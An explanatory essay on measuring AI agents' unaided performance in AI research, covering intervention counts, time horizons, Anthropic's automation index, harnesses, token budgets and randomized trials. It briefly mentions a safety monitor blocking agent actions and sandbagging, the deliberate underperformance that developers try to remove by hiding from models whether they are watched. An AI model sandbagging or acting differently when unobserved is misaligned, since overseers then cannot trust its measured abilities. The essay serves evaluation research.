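When models do real work, nobody reduces the help they get according to a schedule. For example, a programmer might notice that an agent (a model working through a long job with software tools) has opened the wrong file, and type a correction. The record then shows a finished job and one correction, but not how the job would have ended without it.

### How often people step in

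OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its research staff use coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that these tasks "required" an intervention, which is a stronger claim than saying they involved one. A person may step in because the agent is lost, but also to save time or because they have changed their mind about what the work is for. The number of interventions therefore can't establish on its own that the agents need significant steering, although OpenAI says they still do and is in a good position to know.

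Some invented figures show how much the count leaves open. Suppose researchers give agents 100 tasks, with these results:

| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| **No intervention** | 40 | 5 |
| **One or more interventions** | 45 | 10 |

The aided score is 85%, and 45 of the 85 successes, or 53%, involved an intervention. If everybody had kept their hands off, the 45 tasks in the top row would have ended just as they did. The other 55 could have gone either way, so the unaided success rate could be anything from 40% to 95%. (It could exceed 85% because a correction sometimes ruins a job that was going well.)

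In this example, the agents succeeded on 40 of the 45 tasks that nobody touched, or 89%. That rate is probably far above what they could achieve unaided across all tasks, because people leave an agent alone when its work is going well. For the same reason, the interventions look harmful, since only 82% of the tasks with an intervention succeeded.

OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary, and they have further gaps. The success rates exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and researchers decide which tasks to hand over. By mid-August the agents were working 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, so people are unlikely to have watched all of it. Interventions may become rarer because the agents have improved or because their supervisors have less time to watch them.

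### What a fifteen-minute horizon means

An 80% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. To find it, an evaluator plots success against task length, fits a falling curve and finds the length at which the curve crosses 80%. The model may finish much faster than the person. Under Ord's assumption of a constant failure rate, a model with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes would complete 64% of half-hour tasks and 41% of one-hour tasks.

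In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data to estimate a horizon of roughly 15 minutes for the agents, counting only successes without an intervention. He reports that they succeeded alone on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He compares this horizon with METR's estimate of three hours for Claude Mythos Preview on coding tasks, which is 12 times as long. For the newer OpenAI models, he extrapolates from other benchmark scores to estimate about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. He concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest, but concedes that the two sets of tasks are not alike.

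Part of the gap comes from how interventions are counted. Naam counts every task with an intervention as one the agent did not complete alone, which in the invented table gives 40%, the lowest rate consistent with the record. In a benchmark nobody intervenes, so a model that makes a mistake may notice it, recover and get full credit. Fifteen minutes is therefore a sensible figure for deciding how long to leave one of these agents unattended, but a poor estimate of the most it could do.

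Naam also argues that fully autonomous research would require a model to complete a great many such tasks in sequence. That is plausible, but multiplying short-task success rates to predict the result can give an estimate that is too high or too low. Both errors appeared when experimenters compared divided tasks with whole ones.

### Work that a model leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, grades the company's AI research and development on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, the model does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August,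 up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The 26% is a share of the work, not a success rate. A task that Claude leads may still belong at AL4 even if the supervisor sends back four drafts out of five. The zero at AL5 doesn't prove that Claude would fail alone, since a company may require a supervisor whatever its model can do. The rise since February may come from better models, better software or staff who are more willing to delegate, and the index doesn't separate these causes.

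Claude also did much of the measuring. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, including messages between staff, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its most specific level. Claude investigated how people and models carried out these tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the grades. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI work and the lack of a standard method.

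Some of the remaining support is automated. Mint reports that a monitor checks every action of Anthropic's research agents before it takes effect. In August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000. A customer who runs the same model without such a monitor is using a less supported system than the one Anthropic observed.

METR has since examined Anthropic's development work from inside the company, and concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before. It guessed that most of the acceleration was due to AI. Yet The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*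 (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. This suggests that a model can be very useful to people doing a job before it can do that job unaided.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, though it is still worth more than the company's alone.

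### Research without a researcher

At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to make those decisions themselves. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data reaching a model that works on tables has changed in character.

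For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, money for experiments on rented processors, and full web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, so even AI researchers underrated the agents' engineering ability. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

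The agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' own first ideas. But the agents abandoned the ambitious ones after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, then wrote up weak negative findings at length. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents could call on AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again.

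The agents did have some help. Researchers wrote the questions, without hinting at promising approaches. Kirgis and colleagues adjusted the software after pilot runs and added general instructions, such as a minimum time for exploration. During the main runs they fixed a software fault, gave each agent an extra 24 hours and asked for a more readable rewrite. None of this concerned the research question itself, so most of it could count as part of the baseline. The extra day and the rewrite are more doubtful because they came after the agents had submitted drafts. This help was meant to raise the scores, but both of the agents' papers still failed.

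Two rejections are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model. These are fair reasons not to generalise far, though a reviewer would have to be heavily biased to give a publishable paper 1 out of 6.

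The experiment shows what these agents did without a researcher's judgement, but there is no score for the same agents with that help. Nobody ran a copy in which a researcher checked in after five hours and told the agent to try its other two methods. The agent lacked very little if that one remark would have led to an acceptable paper, but a great deal if even three months of weekly meetings would have made no difference.

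### What the software supplies

The harness can also determine how well a model appears to perform. Kirgis and colleagues ran their main experiments in OpenClaw, which works with models from several developers. In an early pilot, GPT-5.3 Codex could not use it effectively, so they switched to Opus 4.8. A score for GPT-5.3 Codex in that harness would have reflected a poor match between the model and the software. A fault in OpenClaw also crashed Opus 4.8's sessions. The repair restarted the agent from its files 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and the agent lost some of what it had in memory each time.

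A further run tested whether the harness explained the poor papers by giving the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The surrounding software restarted the agent whenever it stopped with money and time left, and gave it a review of its draft by another copy of the model. The agent found a more realistic dataset than Opus 4.8 had used, but otherwise failed in much the same ways. This makes the harness a less likely explanation, although one run can't rule it out.

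Suppose a model scores 60% in a plain harness and 95% in one that its developer built to manage long memories, with no person helping in either test. As with the program that divided books for GPT-3, the 95% can count as unaided if the harness works the same way on every task and comes with the product people will use. The 60% is better for comparing models from different developers, provided they can all work properly in the plain harness.

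Even telling a model to "continue" can raise this problem. Kirgis and colleagues mention that, according to the PostTrainBench leaderboard, someone manually prompted GPT-5.5 to carry on each time it stopped before its time was up. If a program sent that message automatically in every run, the message would be part of the harness. But a person who reads the draft and decides that it needs more work has supplied a judgement that the model failed to make.

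### A tight budget can look like inability

An agent may also stop because it has reached the token limit its evaluator set. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model the institute tested could complete its 20-hour simulated attack on a company network with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who set the limit at 10 million would have recorded no completions, even for models able to finish with more tokens.

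Fixed token budgets limit performance most on long tasks. Across the institute's security tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens needed grew with the time a person would take, raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1. A task ten times as long therefore needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. When the budget per task rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the leading models' 80% horizon on narrow security tasks rose from about two hours to 14. The budget alone changed the horizon about sevenfold, which is a reason for caution when comparing Naam's 15 minutes with any benchmark horizon.

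On HealthBench, a set of medical tests, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI found that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an attack, and helps little when such feedback is weak or absent.

This fits the research papers fairly well. Both Opus 4.8 agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and an extra day did not fix either paper, so a shortage of money is an unlikely cause. The fit is less clear for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues accept that running out of money partly explains its weak experiments. A larger budget might have improved them, or the agent might have spent the extra money on early ideas too.

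### Withdrawing help at random

People who work with AI can't reliably judge how much it helps them. According to Infobae, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR considered very weak evidence. METR (2026) had earlier objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report, citing its sample size and framing among other faults.

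A 2025 METR trial shows how wrong users' impressions of AI tools can be. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Afterwards the programmers believed that the tools had cut their time by 20%, but the tools had lengthened it by 19%, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The models date from early 2025, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current ones, but the method is still good.

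A company could reverse this trial by randomly choosing which agents get human help. Researchers would write their instructions as usual before a program assigned each task to ordinary supervision or none, because they would probably write fuller instructions for agents they knew would be alone. Both groups would have the same harness and budget, and graders would not know which group a task came from. Every task would count, including abandoned ones. A supervisor could still stop a dangerous action, but the task would then count as a failure. The agents must also be unable to tell that they are unsupervised, just as models must be unable to tell training from use when developers try to remove sandbagging.

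A trial comparing a model's success with and without supervision does not need to be large. If the model succeeds on 85% of tasks with supervision and 60% without it, a trial with about 50 tasks in each group would detect the difference four times out of five. Detecting a drop from 85% to 75% equally often would take about 250 tasks in each group.

A less demanding version would randomize only when a supervisor types a correction. The software would then either deliver it or withhold it and all later corrections. In the hypothetical record of 100 tasks, people stepped in on 55. If the agents completed 30% of such tasks when the software withheld help, their unaided success rate would be about 40% + 0.3 × 55%, or 57%. This estimate is far more useful than a range of 40% to 95%, and it would mean that the aided score overstates unaided success by 28 points.

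When an agent works inside a closed test environment, an experimenter does not need to choose at random which corrections to withhold. The software can copy the agent's files and conversation at the moment of a correction, then continue one copy with the correction and the other without it. Repeating this several times for each correction would show which ones made a difference. The method fails once an agent has sent an email or changed a shared database, because the second copy can no longer start from the same situation.
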